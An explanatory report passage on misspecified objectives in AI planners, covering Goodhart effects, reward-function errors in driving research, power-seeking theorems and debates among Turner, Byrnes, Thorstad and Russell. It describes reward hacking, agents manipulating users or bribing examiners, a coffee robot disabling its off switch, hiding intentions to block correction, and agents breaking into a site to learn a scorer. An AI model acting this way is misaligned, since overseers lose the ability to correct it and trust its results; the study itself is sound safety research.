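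The pattern in the two-attribute table is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens to agents that plan with a known model. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and gave each a random true reward. They then blended in a second random reward to make proxies increasingly far from the true one, and used value iteration to optimise each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

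In the other four fifths, a wrong objective did no harm of this kind. The figure doesn't carry over to real objectives, because people don't write those by mixing random numbers. But it does show that the effect needs neither a special environment nor a faulty planner.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, so all possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. Optimising the proxy moves the policy through this solid in the proxy's direction. True reward rises too, as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the two-attribute example, this happens at (8, 2), where the robot reaches the limit of 10 units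 and further optimisation starts to make people worse off.

This picture leads to a rule for when to stop optimising. Suppose designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. As optimisation continues, the proxy gains less for each unit of change in behaviour, and designers can stop when the gain falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. The rule prevented a drop in true reward in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy could begin to fall. If designers underestimate θ, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't fall. Like the bound on objective loss, it is useful only to designers who know roughly how wrong their objective is.

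### How much a safe objective would have to contain

More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much designers would have to specify in an objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective defined on outcomes, as an ideal planner does. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages and the code passes simulated tests. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by altering the simulator. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that typed at random would never get such a change accepted.

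Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the number of bits of information about the true objective that a safe written objective must carry:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

V† is the value below which a result counts as a catastrophe, and q is slightly more than the value people would get from an agent that optimised an arbitrary objective. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q. The remaining term, p, is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. It matters because the designers don't know which outcomes will be within reach. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, they have to identify roughly a million safe ones before they can expect one to be available.

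The limit depends on the values assumed. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p at one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by assuming that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designers would need millions or billions of outcomes.

They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one gives no information about the others. People's values are related. Someone who minds a broken vase on Monday will mind one on Tuesday, and one short instruction can cover both days. A second theorem lets all outcomes within a group share a value, and they argue that the number of groups a designer must cover could still be enormous. But it still assumes that the groups are independent, and they leave more realistic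 generalisation to future work. These theorems are therefore stronger evidence that a fixed objective could need a great deal of information than that any real one does. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they recommend updating the objective while the agent works.

### Whether a planner should maximise at all

Suppose a planner scores a large number of plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error. The highest scores mostly belong to good plans if large errors are rarer than large true values, and to overrated plans if large errors are more common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as the errors become more extreme, choosing higher scores at first stops helping and, in the worse case, lowers the expected true value.

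AI alignment researcher Alexander Turner concludes that designers shouldn't build agents that search all plans for the highest score. Such an agent in effect looks for the plans its evaluation gets most wrong, so the evaluation has to be right about every plan the agent could come up with. Turner compares a schoolchild who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging him hard-working, which gives the second child a reason to fool her. People mostly plan like the first child. They think of a few options, rate them and pick a good one, without searching for the option they would rate highest. Turner allows that maximising is safe if the evaluation just lists a few approved plans. The problem arises when people want plans they could not have thought of themselves, which is the main reason for building a powerful planner.

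One objection is that a plan that scores well only because of an error in the planner's internal evaluation might be useless rather than dangerous. Turner answers that the more open-ended the task, the more plans there are and the harder it is to score them all correctly. That makes scoring errors more likely, but whether they cause harm depends on what the evaluation leaves out, as it did with the forgotten y.

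Another reply is that generating plans and choosing the best solves problems very effectively, and nobody has an equally capable substitute that is known to be safe. Unless this kind of planning turns out to be unnecessary, or people can agree not to use it, somebody will build systems that plan this way and will need an objective that makes them safe. Turner doesn't claim to have a method that keeps all the benefits of search without the risks, and he accepts that an agent with bad values would be dangerous however it planned. His argument is a good reason to avoid unlimited search where something weaker will do, but we would still need a good objective.

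There are designs in between. Marklund and colleagues prove that if an agent must stay close to a baseline policy that knows nothing about its environment, some degree of closeness and some proxy will beat the baseline, even if the proxy carries very little information. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of some ordinary range of plans. Suppose that ordinary plans in the two-attribute world lead to any of the possible states with equal probability, and that a quantiliser ranks them by ln x:

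| The agent picks at random from | Average proxy | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| all plans | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| the top half | 1.62 | 2.07 |
| the top 10% | 2.06 | 1.71 |
| the top 1% | 2.23 | 0.73 |
| only the very best | 2.30 | falls without limit |

A moderately selective agent does better than both a random one and a maximiser. The agent's designers would see only the proxy column, which does not show that they should stop at the top half.

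## Readable objectives that experts wrote and got wrong

The designers of that agent can't see the true utility column, but they can read the objective, and someone who looks at ln x might notice that y is missing. If people usually catch omissions this way, an incomplete objective is less dangerous than the theorem about it suggests. Reinforcement learning is a good place to check, because researchers publish their objectives as reward functions, often only a line or two long.

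When an agent scores well on a written objective in a way the objective's authors did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that these terms "unfairly blame the agent", since the agent has correctly optimised a flawed function that people wrote.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

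Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. Thirteen had appeared at leading robotics or machine learning venues, so expert reviewers had read them too. For ten of the papers, they tried to establish every detail of the reward function, usually by writing to the researchers. They then devised eight sanity checks, six of which produced counts:

| Check | Result |
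|---|---|
| Does the function reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk of a crash does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Does the trained car exploit a loophole? | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Did the researchers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
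| Did the paper describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 |

The other two checks are for outcomes the function leaves out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes it counts twice.

The first row concerns reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for behaviour they expect to help, usually to speed up learning. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Russell's textbook advises designers to measure what they want achieved rather than how they think the agent should behave.

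The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how a sensible-looking formula can fail the second check. At each step, it adds up five terms:

```
  1       × metres gained towards the destination
+ 0.05    × increase in speed (km/h)
− 0.00002 × increase in collision damage (from 0 to 1)
− 2       × increase in overlap with the sidewalk (share of the car)
− 2       × increase in overlap with the other lane (share of the car)
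```

Knox and colleagues calculated the total for three versions of a one-kilometre trip:

| Trip | Distance | Speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway at 60 km/h | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner loses 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and can regain them by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A good planner would still not crash on purpose, because arriving scores more. The mistake matters when the planner can't be sure of arriving. If fog creates a probability q of crashing halfway, setting off has an expected score of 1,003 − 502q. This is positive even when a crash is certain, so the planner would drive in any weather. If people would rather leave the car parked when more than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, a crash would have to score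 about minus 100 million to match their preference.

Every term in the function makes sense, including the one for collisions. But one number is the wrong size relative to the others, which is hard to see without adding up the terms over a whole trip.

These scores are for hypothetical trips, not real drives. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, though no other route length would give the parked car the higher score. One of the seven functions that failed came from the racing game, which they say people shouldn't judge by real safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight functions failed.

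The two functions that scored parking above a guaranteed crash still rewarded very risky driving. One, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 point for getting across and takes off 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1 and crashing scores −10.1. A planner with this objective would cross unless it put the chance of a crash above about one in six. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would score driving above parking for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

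Some designers may have made the crash penalty too small on purpose. If the penalty is heavy, a car that is still learning may drive so badly that staying still scores better, and then it never gets any practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true size as the driving improves. An exact planner doesn't need a reduced penalty, because it can calculate the value of driving from its world model. Designers of planners therefore have less reason to distort the objective, but we can't tell from the study how many of these researchers would have written a better one for a planner.

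None of the functions had a catastrophic loophole. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had removed any that existed, since researchers who saw a car driving in circles would change the reward. So people may be better at noticing a bad objective by watching an agent than by reading the objective's formula. But tests reveal only the mistakes the current agent can exploit. In experiments described in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), some agents changed their behaviour abruptly once they passed a certain level of capability, and their true reward fell sharply.

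Readers of nine of the ten papers could not have repeated the calculations properly, because the papers left out details such as what ended a trip or how long a step lasted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, still lists no comprehensive way to validate a reward function other than the same eight checks, and it describes part of the checking as impractical to do by hand.

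### Four numbers in a grid

Nobody can define good driving exactly, so it might be unfair to judge driving researchers by how well they specified it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people from four American research universities a task with a known right answer. Most of the participants were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning.

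The agent in the task moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

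A correct reward function gives the agent 1 point whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that, but 97% of participants added shaping. They had an hour and tried about four functions each on average.

Booth and colleagues then used value iteration, the planning algorithm with the computer-checked proof, to find the best policy under each participant's function. To pass, that policy had to do as well on the actual task as the policy for the correct function, wherever the food and water were. Sixteen of the 30 functions (53%) failed. Twenty-five passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

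One participant, P25, reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The function followed this ranking:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step. If it goes to eat, it walks nine steps at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1 each until it gets thirsty, and walks nine steps back at −1 each. That comes to 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, and the average would be lower if it got thirsty on the way to the food. The best policy for this objective is to drink forever and never eat, which scores nothing on the actual task.

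Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated how good each situation was. Only 30% talked about how rewards add up over time, which is what the agent maximises. One participant, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water and not look for food. But P23's own function gave that situation a reward of 0.5, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

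This study is stronger evidence about exact planners than the driving study because it tested the objectives with an exact planning algorithm, but it covers only one toy task. Participants could win a $10 bonus if an agent trained with their choices was among the ten best performers, so some may have cared more about fast learning than about a correct specification. On the other hand, they had only four numbers to get right and a precise statement of the goal, and designers of real systems seldom have either advantage. Booth and colleagues think their results support treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

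### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

P25 wanted the agent to drink so that it could eat, but rewarded it for not being thirsty as if that were an end in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy studied how small such a reward can be and still do serious damage.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, which it has only a small probability ε of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches an instrumental goal, a means to an end, with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. People want the highest average reward per step.

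Imagine a harvesting machine that waits about 100 days for a crop to ripen, spends a day sharpening its blades, and then brings in the harvest. The true reward is −1 for a day of sharpening and 20 for the harvest. Its designers know that good harvests need sharp blades, so they write +1 for a day of sharpening instead.

| Policy | True average per day | Written average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, sharpen for a day, harvest, repeat | 0.19 | 0.21 |
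| Sharpen every day and never harvest | −1 | 1 |

In the written objective, a harvest is still worth 20 times as much as a day of sharpening. But the machine can sharpen its blades every day and can harvest only once in 102 days. A planner with this objective therefore chooses the policy with the lowest true average.

The written objective would have worked if the crop had ripened in about 10 days, because the normal cycle would then have averaged 1.75 points a day. With a 100-day wait, any reward for sharpening above about 0.2 is too high. Whether 1 and 20 are the right numbers depends on the world model, so nobody can tell by reading the objective alone. Similarly, P23's function passed or failed depending on where the food was.

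For their general result, Marklund and colleagues use the value of a state, which is how much reward an ideal agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. In the harvesting example, being about to sharpen the blades is worth 18.6 more than waiting for the crop, and being about to harvest is worth 19.8 more. The two are almost equal because the harvest is only a day away. Suppose the designers confuse reward with value a little, and write

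(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The machine sharpens forever once β exceeds about 6%. If the harvest is worth 1,000 and the wait lasts 10,000 days, a β of 0.11% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The theorem covers only their three-state example, and they expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real settings. They think the danger is greatest where an agent can rarely reach the states that people care about but can easily repeat a valuable step on the way. They mention two older cases of hand-written rewards. A boat-racing agent received points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. An agent steering a bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination and learned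 to circle it. Both agents learned by trial and error, but an exact planner given the same rewards would have had the same reason to go in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how designers can give hints without changing which policies are best. Designers assign each state a number, called its potential, then reward the agent when the potential increases and penalize it when the potential decreases. The bicycle would gain points by approaching its destination and lose them by riding away, so a full circle would earn nothing. This requires designers to write the true reward separately from the hints. In the driving study, Knox and colleagues found that eight of the papers they examined most closely used shaping, and none of the eight described such a separation.

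### Dantzig's diet

Linear programming is a much older method of exact planning, in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums. The mathematician George Dantzig set out to mechanise the US Air Force's planning in 1946–47. Dantzig (1990) recalls that he began with a model of the national economy and had to give it an objective function "to drive the system".

An early test problem for George Dantzig's optimization method was to find the cheapest mixture of foods that supplied every nutrient a person needs. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) notes that Dantzig's 1990 essay describes his attempt to apply the method to his own diet. In a textbook version, which may be embellished, the computer's first solution included several litres of vinegar a day. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and ran the program again,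 and it recommended about 200 bouillon cubes a day.

The algorithm had worked correctly, since no diet that met the written constraints scored better. Dantzig knew that nobody could live on this diet, but he had not written that into the program, and he noticed the omission only when he saw the answer. Fixing it exposed another omission. He was not harmed, because the program only printed a menu and he could decide whether to follow it.

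### Rewards that change with feedback

People notice a bad objective more easily from its results than by reading it, so designers could let the objective change as results come in. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes something like this for agents that learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human writing. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (*Era of Experience*, 2026). Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

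Silver and Sutton suggest building rewards out of signals from the world, such as health measurements, exam results or profits. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the combination over time. They call this two-level optimisation, with the user's feedback as the higher goal and the signals as the lower one. Anyone could read the list of signals, but the network that combines them would be much harder to read than CARLA's five terms.

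Silver explained the safety benefit in a podcast, using the thought experiment about a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He said a system that received people's distress signals would change its objective as soon as it made too many paperclips. He didn't claim to have the answers and said the idea needed an enormous amount of research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the further argument that real-world processes such as medical studies take time and would slow down reckless progress.

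Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of this type of agent, replied in April 2025 in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He objected that a capable agent could raise any of these signals in ways the user would hate. It could fasten the user's step counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If the goal is a good Spanish exam result in five years, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward only gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

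Byrnes says the two-level version doesn't help, assuming he has understood it correctly. If the network can choose among all the combinations of 100 signals, but every combination would make a powerful agent dangerous, even a clever method of choosing will pick a dangerous one. Byrnes supports this with examples but does not prove it. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody yet has a plan for one that we have strong reason to trust.

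Much of the disagreement is about how long feedback will keep working. Byrnes accepts that designers can already train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off and correct the reward. The driving researchers did this, and Silver's paperclip example works the same way. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its intentions. Silver's example depends on people becoming distressed while they can still intervene, and on the agent having no easier way to stop the distress signals than to stop making paperclips. No experiment described here tests an agent capable enough to settle the question.

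Feedback may also be less reliable in the short term than Byrnes expected. In a comment under his post, he predicted that AI companies would soon stop their newest language models from lying and cheating, without new ideas. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a scorer graded them. But those agents were language models, and Byrnes, Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with a different kind of system.

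Byrnes also considers rewarding the agent only for short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have much less reason to take control of anything, because most of the benefit would come too late to count. But it would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, one of the main attractions of the agents Silver and Sutton want to build.

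## Why a fully understood planner can still seek power

A machine could prevent its own correction, as Byrnes fears, without having a will to survive. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell points out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on.

Suppose the written objective gives a robot 10 points for delivering the coffee and subtracts half a point for any extra job on the way. The robot's world model gives a 10% chance that a person will switch it off before it arrives. If the robot goes straight to the kitchen, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it disables its off switch first, it is sure to deliver the coffee and scores 9.5. An expected-utility planner therefore disables the switch.

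An engineer who understands the parts can show that the planner will do this whenever the chance of an interruption is above 5%. At 2% it would leave the switch alone, because 9.8 is higher than 9.5. No component represents fear or a wish for control. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The machine has no "ill will", and may correctly predict that people would disapprove. In a planner, that prediction is part of the world model. It changes the choice of plan only if the objective gives people's disapproval a score, or if the people who disapprove might interfere.

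The watering controller could not resist in this way, because it can only water or wait, and neither action affects its switch. To resist, an agent needs a world model that includes the switch and an action that affects the switch.

### Measuring power

The coffee robot has one simple objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many of the objectives that someone could give a planner create the same incentive. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they draw a reward function R at random from some distribution, work out how well an ideal agent could do from s under that R, and average over the draws:

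POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total discounted reward that the ideal agent collects, starting in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into an average per step, so the measure doesn't grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

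Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, after which it stays off forever, or stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen, the workshop or the garden. Each of these four states has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently with every value equally likely. The robot maximizes only its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward.

Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best for a quarter of reward functions and staying on is best for three quarters. Any other continuous distribution gives the same split, since only the order of the rewards matters. In the off state, the robot's POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. When the robot can reach all three rooms, its POWER in the long run is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

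We can get the same fraction by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four states. The 10 goes to the off state in 6 of them and to one of the three rooms in the other 18, which is three quarters. With n rooms instead of three, the share of reward functions that favour staying on is n/(n + 1), so with 99 rooms it is 99%.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Turner and colleagues generalise this count to any world with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can see which state it is in. They look at the long-run patterns the agent could settle into, meaning how often it ends up visiting each state. Staying in the kitchen is one pattern, and alternating between two rooms is another. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns. The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average long-run reward, and it has two conditions:

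1. D contains a copy of D′. That is, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D.
2. No state that appears in D or D′ also appears in any other pattern that could be strictly the best for some reward function.

Then for most reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal pattern. Here "most" means that, among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to the states, at least as many favour D over D′ as favour D′ over D. If D also has a spare pattern that could be strictly the best, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

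At the fork, D is the three rooms and D′ is the off state, and swapping the labels "off" and "kitchen" gives the copy. More generally, a corollary shows that average-reward agents tend not to end up in any one permanent state when they could settle in at least two others. An agent can't leave the off state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid being switched off. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single final screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving, although hardly any resemble the game's real score.

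The theorem applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. A related result covers agents that discount future reward, but it requires a more symmetrical world, in which everything the agent could do after one action has a copy among the things it could do after the other.

It is also not true by definition that good plans seek POWER. In one counterexample, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, it only delays the agent in reaching a state it could have gone to directly.

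Turner and colleagues warn that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In the thesis, Turner predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, which is a much stronger claim than that most reward functions favour staying on at a fork.

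### Planners that fall short of the best plan

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent finds the best plan. It considers any procedure that selects an outcome based on an adjustable input, such as a utility function. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every input that favours A can be rearranged into one that favours B. Suppose each input that favours A can be rearranged into n different inputs that favour B, and no two inputs that favour A produce the same one. Then among the rearrangements of any input, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

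At the fork, n is 3. Whenever being off has the highest score, the engineer can swap that score with the kitchen's, the workshop's or the garden's, and each swap makes the robot stay on. The robot is just as likely to stay on if it isn't a perfect optimiser and instead picks at random between its two highest-scoring outcomes. Being off is one of those two in 12 of the 24 arrangements, and the robot picks it half the time in those, so it ends up off in a quarter of all cases. Any rule that depends only on the scores gives the same result, because across all the arrangements it picks each of the four states equally often.

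A general-purpose planner, such as verified value iteration, is retargetable by design because it accepts whatever rewards people supply. The result doesn't apply to a machine that always shuts down when someone reaches for the switch, whatever its objective, but its designers must build in that behaviour separately from the objective.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable learning algorithms are also easier to retarget. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects treasure in a series of rooms. An early deep learning agent, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so rewarding it for objects in other rooms could not make it leave. An algorithm that could also reach a sword three rooms away would stay in the first room if a key there were worth more than the sword, and would leave if the designers swapped the two values. Turner and Tadepalli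 establish this for simplified cases and speculate about the rest.

It also matters whether the input assigns scores to actions or to outcomes. At the start of the game the player can take five actions, only one of which is to climb down the ladder. If designers score the actions, most settings favour something other than climbing down, even if every other action would kill the player. If they score the final outcomes, most settings favour whichever action keeps the player alive. The planners in this report score outcomes.

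### When "more power" has no answer

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how far we can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. He objects that if power simply means being able to get what you want, the claim that agents find it useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to defend the nontrivial part of the claim. He models agents that face a finite tree of choices and chance events, where each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. The agents' utility functions are random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and an agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

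One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. Survival usually gives more power, because a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one does, or do something else. If one position lets the agent improve on every lottery in the other in any direction, as more money or energy roughly might, a random agent will almost certainly choose it. It will also accept a small enough risk to get there. These results hold for any such utility function and don't require the repeated rewards that Turner and colleagues assume.

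Real choices are rarely that simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

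| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants the one good outcome. Nobody can say in general which position gives more power, so someone who knows nothing about the agent's utilities can't predict its choice.

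The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes firmer as the agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would give up a good deal for absolute power, unless its prospects were already excellent. Tarsney thinks the theory would predict much less about agents in a crowded world where none could hope to come close to absolute power. In his sense of the word, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends will all accept any pizza toppings that one of them suggests, each friend has absolute power over the toppings.

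### From keeping options open to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines how much they would have to prove to support fears of an AI takeover. Showing that power would help with many goals isn't enough, because an agent can have several goals and refuse to sacrifice one for another. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it even if he were sure of escaping. Fears of a takeover are justified only if agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control.

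Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues mostly show that agents avoid being shut down. That would help explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. He also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

Another objection is to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can never leave, in which it might, for example, count sheep. At the fork, the agent would choose between nine Dreamland states and three rooms, and Dreamland would be best for nine of the twelve reward functions. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter it. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard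 the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

This seems to me the most damaging of Thorstad's objections, because the theorems don't specify how finely to divide the world into states. The three rooms could just as easily be modeled as thirty shelves. The three-quarters figure comes from a model with four states, and dividing the world differently would give a different fraction.

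Thorstad's last objection is that counting rearranged objectives doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to have a bad one. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a thief, but that doesn't make him lucky to be honest, because his upbringing could not easily have produced the swapped values. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, almost all rearrangements would make him a criminal, but he would be no more dangerous than before. He thinks that a machine that is reasonably good at learning values similarly won't end up with just any arrangement of them.

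### One particular written objective

For the agents in this report, the engineers can read the objective and work out whether it favours resisting shutdown. Let S be the number of points the coffee robot gets if someone switches it off. Going straight to the kitchen is then worth 0.1S + 9 points, compared with 9.5 for disabling the switch, so the robot leaves the switch alone if S is at least 5. If S is above 10, the robot has the opposite problem, because it scores more by being switched off than by delivering coffee. A planner that knew how to annoy people into switching it off would do that.

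| Points for being switched off | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| 0 | disables the switch |
| 7 | fetches the coffee and leaves the switch alone |
| 12 | gets itself switched off, if it can |

The safe range also depends on the world model. If the chance of an interruption rises to 50%, S has to be between 9 and 10. A value of S that worked in a house with few interruptions could therefore fail in a busier one, just as the reward for sharpening blades was safe with a short growing season and harmful with a long one.

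Designers often don't choose a value for S. Someone who writes an objective for fetching coffee probably won't mention being off, so being off scores zero. This omission favours resisting shutdown more reliably than a random objective would. At the fork, a random objective gives the off state the same average score as each of the rooms, while an ordinary task objective gives it zero until the task is done.

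Other features of ordinary objectives discourage resistance. The tidying robot loses a point for every step, so once the rubbish is in the bin it has nothing to gain from moving. The tendency to keep options open, which the theorems describe, can also be a good thing. Turner and colleagues suggest that most reward functions would lead an agent to avoid smashing a vase straight away, because smashing it closes off possibilities. But a result about most objectives doesn't guarantee how an agent with a particular objective will behave. The tidying robot smashed a vase because its objective rewarded the shorter route.

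Thorstad is more optimistic about systems built on language models. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. What a system says in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Thorstad's argument also depends on the system not receiving its goals as a hard-coded formula, and he accepts that such formulas can go badly wrong. A planner with a written objective does receive its goals that way. Its designers can read the objective, but they can't count on the planner to apply any common sense beyond it.

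### LeCun and Russell on safeguards

In their September 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, which animals have because of evolution. Russell replied in a public online exchange with LeCun and others. He described a small decision problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the machine can press a button that stops that person. The best policy is to press the button, even though the problem gives the machine no drive of any kind.

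LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He thought anyone able to build such a machine would have the sense to give it safeguards, and that designers could add terms to the objective when they saw unforeseen behaviour. Russell answered that writing the safeguards is the hard part.

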